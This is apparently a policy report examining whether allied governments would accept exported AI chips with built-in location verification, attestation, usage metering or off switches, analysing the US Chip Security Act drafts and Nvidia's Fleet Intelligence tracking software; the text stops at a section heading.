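# Would Allied States Accept AI Chips with Built-In Governance Mechanisms from a Foreign Supplier?

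## What foreign buyers are being asked to accept

An AI chip is a processor built to do the enormous number of multiplications and additions needed to train and run an AI model. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors, and operators wire thousands of them together into clusters in data centres. A handful of American companies design most of the advanced ones. Nvidia is by far the largest seller, and AMD, Google and Amazon also design their own. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, does most of the manufacturing for these companies. A newcomer faces very high design costs, a queue for TSMC's best production lines, and customers whose programmers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's products. A foreign government that wants a large modern cluster therefore has few suppliers to choose from.

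The same concentration gives the US government leverage over where chips go. Since 2022 it has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government considers sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, and that Congress is close to barring sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months. Chinese companies want more chips than they can lawfully buy, so there is profit in diversion, the movement of exported chips to a place or user that the export licence does not allow.

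The known cases are substantial, though most are still allegations. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. It also cites an alleged plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million (about $283,000 each, closer to the price of a whole server than of a single chip). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Hendrix's *Transcript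 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows that senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Smugglers usually need a lawful first buyer in a country where the United States permits sales, so a measure aimed at China also affects buyers in those countries.

On-board governance mechanisms are functions in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) or its supporting software that let someone other than the operator verify or limit the chip's use. Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a key proposal for strengthening enforcement. Usage metering records how much computation a chip or cluster has done, and sometimes what kind. Remote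 attestation is a signed statement from a chip that lets a distant party check the chip's identity and the software it runs. These three mechanisms send information out of the data centre. An off switch lets an outside party disable or slow a chip, or stops the chip if nobody renews its licence.

### Four parties

The supplier, the company that designs and sells the chip, wants to sell as widely as Washington permits without giving customers a reason to look elsewhere. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed mandatory tracking in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own engineers may disagree. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately agreed they could implement tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is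 Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster cosponsors the tracking bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But his account became more credible at the end of November, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use tracking software.

The US government has two conflicting aims for chip exports. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants confidence that exported chips do not "end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The government also wants other countries to build their AI on American technology, but every condition it attaches makes that technology a little less attractive.

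The operator, which runs the chips, may be a cloud company, a university, a ministry or a national laboratory. It wants the machines to stay up, its customers' work to stay private, and hackers to gain no new way in. The host state, the country where the chips are located, wants its own law to govern the data centre. It also wants the hospitals or armed forces that depend on the data centre to keep their service during a dispute with the United States. The operator and host state often want the same thing, but an operator can price a risk into a contract, while a government responsible for national security may not be able to.

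### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a general legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed as H.R. 3447. *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, dates the proposal to 15 May 2025. The bill's wording has changed considerably since then, mostly in ways a foreign buyer would welcome.

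The original text of Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before its export to any foreign country. The requirement also covered re-exports (from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (between users in the same foreign country), so it would apply to a sale between two German companies. Exporters would have to report credible information that someone had moved a chip, passed it to another user or tampered with it.

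The bill's next provisions were more worrying for a buyer. Within a year the Secretary would study additional mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", which check what kind of computation a chip is doing, and methods to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The second is effectively an off switch for those chips. The Secretary could choose mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considered appropriate, and would have to mandate them within two years of finishing the study. Nothing in the text ruled out a kill switch, and the only line on confidentiality required the Secretary to prioritise it.

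As an incentive, the sponsors suggested in the bill's opening section that better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners. This suggestion has no legal force, though the bill also called for the Secretary to recommend where controls could be relaxed.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote that day and described support from both parties. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main changes, which doubled the deadline to a year and let Commerce choose among about four options, including location verification and on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, argues that "periodic" audits give a smuggler time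 to move the evidence, and that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice. That seems right for enforcement, but it would make audits much harder for a host state to accept, because American-mandated inspectors would arrive at its data centres with little or no notice.

On 28 June 2026 Huizenga offered the act again as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, changes the question that a mechanism must answer. The 2025 bill asked where a chip is. The amendment asks whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that the Secretary adds. Commerce could satisfy itself in several ways:

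- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for;
- "ping-based" location checks against a trusted server, through software or firmware;
- some other method, or a combination, that shows with significant confidence that no diversion has occurred.

The attestations on that list are statements by a company and are unrelated to remote attestation, in which the chip signs the statement.

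The amendment requires a report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, draft rules within 270 days, and a final rule within a year. The requirement itself must also take effect within that year. The amendment covers only chips meant for data centres, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

The amendment, unlike the 2025 bill, provides that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). However, the clause does not forbid the Secretary from requiring them. A neighbouring clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export control law, so a later administration that wanted a kill switch could look for authority there. Under a further clause, the section does not mandate location checks that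 need physical changes to hardware. Location checks would therefore have to rely on software and firmware, which a supplier can usually alter after the sale.

The newer version of the bill drops workload verification, the modification of illicitly acquired chips, and the open-ended reference to any foreign policy objective from the list of things to study. The Secretary may still examine any other method appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The first review is due within two years of enactment, followed by annual reviews for three years, and the Secretary may then require "enhanced" mechanisms on later exports and transfers. Neither version mentions usage metering by name, but both let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end-user of each exported chip, which would give it a fairly complete picture of who owns advanced computing in a friendly country.

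Neither text exempts allies. The omission looks deliberate, because Mast (2026), a separate June amendment on chip licensing, defines "allied country" using an existing list in the export regulations. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying in December that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Huizenga's amendment allows Commerce to vary the mechanism by region and by party according to the risk of diversion, and requires it to work out how the rules would apply in countries with data localisation or privacy laws. Germany might get an annual audit, for example, while another country gets pings. But the Secretary would make that decision and could reverse it.

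The amendment does draw one distinction by nationality, between operators. The company attestation route depends on a finding that an American-headquartered firm or its subsidiary keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Under that wording, an American cloud company in Frankfurt could sign a statement, while a German competitor there would need an audit, a ping or some special arrangement. A government that wants to depend less on American clouds may object to this more than to the location check.

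The drafters also considered that buyers might leave. Commerce must compare foreign chips with American ones every year, and it may waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

As of 5 December 2026 the act is not law. In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the defence bill along with two other export control measures (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, agreed on 3 December. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, wrote that the text could appear within days, and the House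 Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no final compromise. The act's chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but its exact wording is less certain. Faisal describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. This is consistent with the June amendment, but it does not show whether the kill-switch clause survives.

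### What would count as acceptance

Acceptance means willingly buying and using chips with the mechanism working, and continuing to do so over time. A government that installs the chips and lets them report, but pays for a rival design so that it can stop buying them, is only complying. Acceptance and compliance look the same in a supplier's sales figures, and while Nvidia has so few competitors, strong sales are poor evidence for either side of the debate. Better evidence is what sort of work a buyer trusts to the chips, whether it funds a substitute, and whether it keeps buying the chips once a substitute exists.

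Whether Washington needs compliance or acceptance from foreign buyers depends on which of its aims comes first. Compliance is enough to catch smugglers for a few years, but Washington needs acceptance to keep other countries on American technology for longer than that.

The answer will also differ by buyer. European governments have strict data protection law and have long worried about depending on American technology, and they would judge a reporting chip partly as another example of that dependence. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection, which makes open refusal risky, but the American chip industry also depends on their companies for parts, machinery and manufacturing. They and the Netherlands may weigh the Chip Security Act together with its companion in the defence bill, the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment by ASML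 and Tokyo Electron and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. The Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, are partners but not treaty allies. They want very large numbers of chips, and American officials have worried about their ties to China, so they have reason to accept conditions in exchange for access. Private clouds and neoclouds care most about cost, uptime and what their customers will tolerate, so their consent is weak evidence of what a defence ministry would agree to.

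There are three main views of how these buyers will behave. The first is that allies would accept the mechanisms because no other chips are as good, a location check is a small burden on an honest buyer, and verified buyers may get more chips with less paperwork. The second is that allies would resist because a function controlled by a foreign government creates a security vulnerability and gives that government political leverage. On this view, even allies that complied would start looking for alternatives. The third is that allies would accept the mechanisms only under shared control, with the buyer or a body it trusts able to inspect the mechanism, see what it reports and block changes to it.

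## How the mechanisms work and what each gives the supplier

All four mechanisms depend on a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer stores in each chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that chip. The supplier can therefore identify a chip on another continent, as long as the two can exchange messages.

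Many chips that foreign buyers already own have such a key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the keys Nvidia fuses into its H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. The paper surveys 20 governance mechanisms and rates each as "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering but no basic research), "requires R&D" (plausible, but with no working prototype) or "speculative".

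### Location verification

The usual design measures delay. A trusted server at a known location, called a "landmark", sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare a reply in advance and store it on a machine closer to the landmark.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or roughly 200,000 km a second. Suppose the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the challenge left. The signal has covered the distance twice, so:

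distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 200 km

The chip is at most 200 km from the landmark. The strict physical limit is 300 km, because a radio link can carry a signal at nearly the speed of light. Either limit is enough to distinguish a chip in Frankfurt from one in Shenzhen, about 9,000 km away. A reply from Shenzhen would take 90 milliseconds through a perfectly straight fibre and 60 milliseconds at the speed of light.

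Real networks are slower than this. Cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Every extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the estimate. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, so a compliant data centre with a poor connection may fail a check. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Frankfurt while its private key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify protecting that key as the main security issue for this kind of check. To reduce false alarms, a landmark can repeat the ping and keep the fastest reply. Several landmarks around a site also narrow the chip's possible location to the area where their circles overlap.

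Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of locating a chip by timing at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That distance corresponds to about 0.3 milliseconds of round-trip time, so this accuracy requires a landmark near the data centre and a very direct connection. Even at 20 miles, timing alone could not reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. Buyers keep some privacy because timing indicates the city and not the building, but the network address on the reply may reveal more.

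CSET also compared pings with other methods. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explains in an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates from network layout all fell short on security, and some failed on other criteria too. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that GPS is easy to fake and that its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

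That result strongly supports using pings to generate leads for inspectors to follow up, as CSET recommends. But a failed check does not prove smuggling. A chip that does not respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a firewall. A cluster that a defence ministry keeps off outside networks cannot respond unless someone puts a landmark inside the perimeter.

Published cost estimates for location verification vary widely. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, put the cost of setting up a software-only system and running it for several years at under $1 million, assuming several dozen landmarks. Transformer later reported an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers that Google already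 rents out, so the real cost could be lower. Even $12.5 million is less than a tenth of the value of the chips in the $170 million smuggling plot that US authorities allege.

Passing the check shows that a particular chip was switched on, connected and roughly where it should be, but not who is using it. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer every ping correctly while a company in Beijing rents it over the internet. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of the work as separate things to verify. The US Commerce Department has written separate rules for remote access, which Nvidia says it will apply worldwide.

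Over time, the supplier or whoever runs the landmarks would build up a record of which city each chip is in and when it is online. The check would not let either of them slow or stop a chip. Recent chip models would need a firmware update but no new circuits. James Petrie, a chip security specialist and former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that the update would not be much work for Nvidia, and IAPS thought it might take as little as six months. Ansari rates the software version as near-term but says a version with strong protection against tampering would require R&D.

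### Remote attestation

A location check uses the chip's signature only to establish which chip is replying. Attestation adds a signed description of the software on it:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores the private key in the chip. The supplier signs a certificate that links the matching public key to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts up, its root of trust (the small part that holds its secret keys and on which its other security checks rest) checks the supplier's signature on the firmware before running it. It also computes a "measurement" of the firmware, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the code.
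3. The verifier, the party or server that receives the chip's reports and judges them, sends a random number. The chip signs the number and the measurement together.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with a list of approved versions, which normally comes from the supplier.

Most of the power in this arrangement comes from holding the keys.

| Key | Who holds it | What it allows |
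|---|---|---|
| Chip's private key | The chip alone, if the design works | Signing reports as that chip |
| Certificate-signing key | Supplier | Vouching that a chip is genuine |
| Firmware-signing key | Supplier | Approving the firmware that a chip will run |
| Public keys | Anyone, including the verifier | Checking signatures |

The operator paid for the chip but holds none of the private or signing keys. It can read the reports and run a verifier, but it cannot make the chip accept firmware that the supplier has not signed.

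Suppliers built attestation for commercial reasons. A hospital that rents chips from a cloud company may want proof that the company cannot read its patients' records. The usual solution is a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data even from the owner of the hardware. Nvidia sells this feature as "confidential computing". The hospital is the verifier, and it uses the attestation report to check on the cloud company. A governance scheme could use the same equipment with the supplier, or a government, as the verifier, so governance by attestation needs little new silicon. For the same reason, a buyer cannot avoid the capability by refusing governance features, because many of its own customers want it.

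Attestation of firmware works today, but attestation of what a customer is doing with the chip is much harder. In principle, a developer could prove that it had run a particular safety test, or that a training run had stayed under some limit, without handing over the model. Ansari cites Heim and colleagues' earlier judgement that detailed checks of this kind were not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data. Confidential computing on the H100 also did not cover jobs spread over several GPUs, which matters because the largest training runs use thousands of chips. Nvidia planned to add multi-GPU support in a later generation. Ansari rates attestation that builds on existing commercial features as near-term, and attestation that could withstand a hostile state as requiring R&D.

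People with physical access to the hardware have defeated some attestation systems, and Ansari describes the record of SGX, an older Intel design, as cautionary. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

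An honest buyer has no reason to attack its own chips, so its bigger concern is probably what the reports contain. From them, the verifier learns which chips the buyer has, how it has configured them and which firmware version each one runs. The firmware versions are sensitive because security updates fix known weaknesses, and an intruder could use a list of machines without the latest update to choose targets. A ministry would want to know who could read that list and how well they protected it.

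The attestation report doesn't let the supplier control the chip, but the supplier can revoke the chip's certificate. The chip then keeps running, but software that requires a valid attestation will no longer work with it. For example, a hospital system that releases its decryption keys only to attested chips would stop working. The firmware-signing key gives the supplier more power, because a signed update can change anything the firmware controls. Operators usually choose when to install updates, but they can't put off security fixes indefinitely.

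### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest working example is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for monitoring data centres. The operator installs a software agent on its machines. According to TechInformed, which relays a Reuters report, the agent collects telemetry (readings on how the chips are running) and estimates the chips' location from how long messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. PC Gamer, drawing on the same report, says that the location feature uses the chips' confidential computing functions and could indicate which country they are in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and that Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to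 run it.

Nvidia told Reuters that the agent would monitor "health, integrity and inventory". Its December 2025 announcement of the service listed power use, utilisation, memory bandwidth, temperatures, software configuration and errors among the things that an operator could watch. Most of this is routine information for a data centre operator, but an outsider who had it could multiply the number of chips by their utilisation to get a rough estimate of how much computing the operator has done. A buyer that agreed only to a location check would therefore want to know whether the compulsory version of Fleet Intelligence also sends utilisation figures to Nvidia. The operator's customers have a similar interest. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, advises German companies that rent from neoclouds on what to clarify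 about the service.

Nvidia planned to enable the location feature on Blackwell chips first, because they have stronger attestation than the two previous generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Ampere. It was considering options for the older chips. This leaves a weak spot in enforcement for some years, since smugglers have moved large numbers of Hopper chips, which are still useful.

In the December announcement, Nvidia also described the telemetry as read-only and said it intended to publish the agent's source code. With the code, a buyer's engineers could check what the agent collects, compile the agent themselves and compare its traffic with what the code should produce. But they could not learn from the code how the chip's firmware produces the signed reply, or what Nvidia does with the data on its servers.

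Nvidia designs the chips, signs their firmware, runs the servers and judges the results. CSET sees a possible conflict of interest in such arrangements. It recommends that the landmark and reporting servers be run by a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. That would address the US government's worry that a seller may be lenient with its customers. It would do less to reassure a foreign government, which would still be reporting to a body certified by an American agency.

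Fleet Intelligence is fairly weak technically. The operator installs the agent and can remove it or block its traffic. Nvidia would notice that the reports had stopped and could refuse to sell the operator more chips, but it could not use the agent, which is read-only, to turn off chips the operator already has.

### Usage metering

All cloud companies already use the simplest form of metering, recording how many chips each customer rents and for how long so they can bill for it. Ansari rates this kind of record as currently deployable. But the operator keeps the record, so a supplier or government that doesn't want to rely on the operator's word has to get the figure from the chip.

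The H100 has suitable counters. Ansari, citing RAND research, lists performance counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and data passing between chips. Engineers use these counters to find faults and speed up programs. The counters were not designed to resist an owner trying to lower the readings, and Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest of the proposed designs against a determined cheat.

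A governance meter would therefore add signed logs. At regular intervals, the chip would record the count, the time and perhaps a label for the job, then sign the entry with its private key. Each entry would include a hash of the previous one, so nobody could delete a week of heavy use without breaking the chain. A verifier would collect the logs from every chip in the cluster and add up the counts.

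The arithmetic is simple. Take a cluster of 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which do useful work at 40% of their maximum rate for 30 days (2.6 million seconds):

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,600,000 ≈ 10²⁴ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This cluster would have to run continuously for almost ten months to reach that threshold.

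If the cluster belonged to a state laboratory, the monthly total alone would give the supplier a fair idea of the largest model the laboratory could have trained. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text the model reads). At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁴ operations would train a model with about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. The laboratory could have chosen a different model size and amount of data, but it could not have trained a model requiring 10²⁶ operations in that month.

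The total does not show that the laboratory trained a model, because it might have spent the month simulating weather or nuclear weapons. A log that counted low-precision and high-precision calculations separately would resolve much of this doubt, because AI work mostly uses low precision and physical simulations often need high precision. Daily entries would also show patterns of use. Steady use of every chip for six weeks would suggest a single training run, while use that rises and falls with office hours would suggest staff consulting a finished model. A sudden jump to full capacity during a diplomatic crisis would interest any intelligence service, even without access to the laboratory's code.

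Workload classification automates this kind of inference. Software estimates what kind of job is running from readings such as power use, network traffic and memory bandwidth. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data from an MIT supercomputer identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those users were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested how far accuracy falls when users are. Ansari therefore rates classification as deployable now where the operator cooperates and near-term where it does not. Scher and Thiergart, who assume a hostile state is hiding its workloads, think classification from power use and similar readings is likely to be difficult.

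An error rate of 5% could also be a serious problem for an honest laboratory. If the laboratory ran 2,000 jobs a year unrelated to AI training, and the classifier misclassified 5% of them, it would have to explain 100 false alarms. The published accuracy figure does not give the false alarm rate, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more thorough approach, "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of all the work its chips have done, and the verifier tests parts of it, for instance by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This could work against a much more determined cheat than classification could, but the operator has to account to the verifier for nearly all of its work to prove that it did not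 carry out such a run. A signals intelligence agency would almost certainly refuse to do that, though a university might agree.

Secure on-chip metering does not yet exist as a product, and Ansari rates it as requiring R&D. One proposal, FlexHEG, would add a separate security processor in a sealed enclosure. Ansari quotes an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, and four more years to deploy it widely enough to matter. On that schedule, a programme that began now would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A cruder version that signs the readings from existing counters could arrive much sooner and might satisfy a regulator that mostly trusts the operator.

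The supplier would learn more from metering than from any other reporting mechanism, because metering covers the buyer's activity as well as its equipment. A meter that only reports gives the supplier no control over the chip. A crude meter needs new firmware, and a secure one needs new hardware.

### Off switches

Most serious proposals for an off switch use a licence that runs out. The chip starts with an allowance, which it uses up as it works. Before the allowance reaches zero, the operator asks the licence issuer, which may be the supplier or another authority, for more. The chip generates a random number, the issuer signs a licence that includes the number, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory. If the signature is valid, the chip adds to its allowance. The random number prevents the operator from using the same licence twice.

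Petrie's design is the most detailed. Ansari describes it as thousands of small security blocks placed all over the chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip cannot work without. A block whose allowance ran out would introduce errors, making the chip useless. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5%. Having so many blocks protects the mechanism, because disabling one achieves very little. The weakness is that the blocks are spread across the chip's surface with no sealed boundary around them.

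RAND has described a milder version in which a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 1,000 such chips would do the work of ten. RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product through which customers pay to unlock features in processors they already own. Customers have accepted licences for extra features, but that is weak evidence that they would accept a licence for the whole chip.

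If the licence counts operations instead of days, its expiry date isn't fixed in advance but depends on how heavily the chips are used. A laboratory that ran its chips harder in an emergency would therefore use up its allowance sooner. An allowance of 10²¹ operations would last each chip in the example above 29 days at 40% use, but less than 12 days at full speed.

A licensed chip stops when its licence expires unless it receives a new one, whereas a remote shutdown works only if someone decides to send a command and the command arrives. Licensing is therefore effective against smugglers, who can block incoming messages but cannot forge a signature. However, a bankruptcy, an attack on the licence server or a lost signing key could also stop the chips of a customer who had done nothing wrong. Disconnecting a cluster from the internet does not keep its licence from expiring, although the operator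 can carry in a new one by hand, so licensing can work in classified facilities where pings cannot.

Licensing shares most of its parts with the other mechanisms. It uses a protected key and signature checks, as attestation does, and random numbers to prevent reuse, as all the mechanisms do. An allowance that falls with each operation is a usage meter that counts down. The authority could also require a successful location check before issuing a licence. Brass and Aarne call this combination region locking in their IAPS study of location checks. Licensing adds a rule for when the chip must stop and ties that rule to something the chip needs to run.

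Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches. Ansari rates hardware off switches as requiring R&D, and new chips would take years to replace the ones now in use. The kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act would not prohibit such switches, although CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that it "explicitly forbids" them.

A supplier that controls the firmware could also attempt a cruder off switch without new hardware, by signing an update that makes the chip slow down or stop when its licence expires. Smugglers could refuse the update, so this would be a poor way to catch them. It would work much better against ordinary customers, who would eventually install the update because they need the supplier's security fixes.

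## The case that allies would accept

Most of the people who expect allies to accept location checks are campaigning for the Chip Security Act. They describe a bargain in which the buyer shows where its chips are and the United States sells it more chips with less delay. None of them argues that allies would accept other mechanisms, such as usage metering or an off switch. CAIS Action Fund, the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, recommends the bill partly because it "verifies where chips are, not what they compute".

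Some of the campaigners would profit from a mandate. Kit Conklin, who wrote the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, is a senior vice president at Exiger, a supply chain risk firm. In June 2026 six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive technology, including GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. All six would probably benefit from its requirements, according to NBC News's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but none of the campaigners is a foreign buyer, so their claims about what foreign buyers want need independent evidence.

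### The bargain in its holders' words

CAIS Action Fund argues in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that without location verification, the Bureau of Industry and Security faces "an impossible choice: protect our technology or promote adoption" of American AI. Honest buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers if the bureau restricted exports broadly, but smugglers would also buy the chips if it approved exports freely. With verification, the fund argues, Washington could sell more to partners it trusts, and allies would "stick with superior American technology because they can reliably access it". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also backs the bill, expects it to enable the "aggressive diffusion" of American AI technology.

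The campaigners add that the buyer gives up very little, because a location check reveals only a chip's rough location, the chips can already do most of what the check requires, and operators want to track expensive hardware anyway. If all of this is true, an honest buyer benefits greatly, gives up almost nothing, and has no reason to refuse. The claim that the buyer gives up little holds up fairly well for a simple location check, but the claim of a large benefit is much weaker.

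### Would verified buyers get easier access?

Chip smuggling is real and probably widespread. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. *The Chip Security Act* (GeoComply and the American Security Fund, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smuggled chips provide up to 40% of China's capacity for training AI models. It also cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used chips that had been installed in data centres in other countries, passed inspection there, and were then dismantled and shipped to China. A single inspection cannot prevent chips from being moved afterwards, but a regular ping could reveal the move.

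Conklin writes that half of the GPUs shipped to Malaysia in May 2025 ended up in China. If that is right, a ban on sales to Malaysia would have blocked one legitimate chip for every smuggled one, and Malaysian buyers would have benefited a lot from a reliable way to tell legitimate chips from smuggled ones.

Washington has since done roughly what the campaigners warn about. On 19 November 2026 it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Thailand is a US treaty ally. This is good evidence that officials who can't tell honest buyers from smugglers will restrict whole countries.

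However, the dilemma leaves out some alternatives. The November rule excludes qualifying buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States, so Commerce can distinguish between buyers without built-in chip mechanisms. It could also hire more inspectors. Conklin himself reports that the bureau has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

The bigger gap is that neither the 2025 bill nor the June 2026 amendment promises easier access to chips in return for verification. Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced the Senate version of the bill, did say that with these security measures "we can continue to expand access to U.S. technology", according to MeriTalk, and the six companies predicted "faster export approvals" and "larger transactions" in their letter. But under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce would only have to send Congress "any recommendations" for more flexible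 controls within 210 days. It could recommend nothing, or recommend a change and never make it. A licence exemption for chips that pass their checks would be a binding promise, but neither text contains one.

Recent practice isn't much more encouraging. The November rule excludes buyers based on where their parent company has its headquarters, not on whether their chips report their location. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that its tracking software would be compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, but it offered them no extra supply or faster delivery in exchange. Nvidia seems to offer a commercial version of the bargain in Southeast Asia, where cloud companies must join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But Nvidia grants only partner status, and the US government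 can still refuse the licence.

Verification would also not remove some causes of delay. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that staff shortages, licensing bottlenecks and changes of policy at the bureau could slow chip exports, according to CSET's summary of *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck*. Conklin expects the bureau to need more staff to handle the location data. If Congress didn't pay for them, licensing staff might have even less time to process licences.

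The November rule also requires a licence for chips in any data centre, wherever it is, that gives Chinese companies remote access to "significant" computing power. A Malaysian operator could pass every location check and still have to satisfy Commerce about its customers. Conklin wants officials to consider the buyer's ownership, senior managers, behaviour and cloud access controls as well as the location of its chips.

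A record of passed checks would probably still help a buyer, because it would give licensing officers evidence, where they now rely mostly on paperwork. The benefit would depend on how much the officers trusted the checks. CSET favours pings over most alternatives but warns that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. The buyer would also have to accept the checks before knowing whether they would lead to better treatment.

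### How much would the buyer give up?

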